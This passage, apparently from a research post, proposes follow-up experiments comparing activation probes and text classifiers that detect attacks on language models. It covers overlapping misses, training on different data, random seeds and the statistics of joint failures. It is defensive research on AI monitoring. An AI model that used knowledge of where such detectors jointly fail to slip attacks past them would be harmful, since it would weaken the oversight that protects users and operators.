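Testing a probe trained on the broad set alongside a text classifier trained on the familiar set would also show whether a company could benefit from deliberately training its detectors on different data. Their misses might overlap less, but that helps only if the lower overlap makes up for the higher miss rate of the detector with the narrower training.

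Three additions would make the results easier to interpret. A second text classifier, trained on the same data but built from another company's model, would show how much overlap to expect without a probe. A detector that retrains only the model's last few layers, like Anthropic's hybrid from 2025, would help show whether the linear probe or the activations themselves limit accuracy. The researchers could also test prompted probing, a method in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) that combines a task prompt with a trained probe. If this eliminated the gap on stories, the original probe's lack of a task instruction would be a likely cause.

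The researchers should train each detector from several random starting points, since the results of Kramár and colleagues varied so much from one starting point to another. They would also need a lot of attacks. If each detector misses 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, they will both miss the same attack about once in a set of 100, and three joint misses could easily be luck. In a set of 1,000, they would have about ten joint misses, and 30 would be very hard to explain by chance.

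Some of this analysis needs no new training. Kramár and colleagues could match the two detectors' verdicts on each conversation in the multi-turn test and count the attacks that both missed. If the test had 259 attacks, of which the selected probe missed 68 and Flash missed 35, independent errors would produce about nine joint misses on average, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time.
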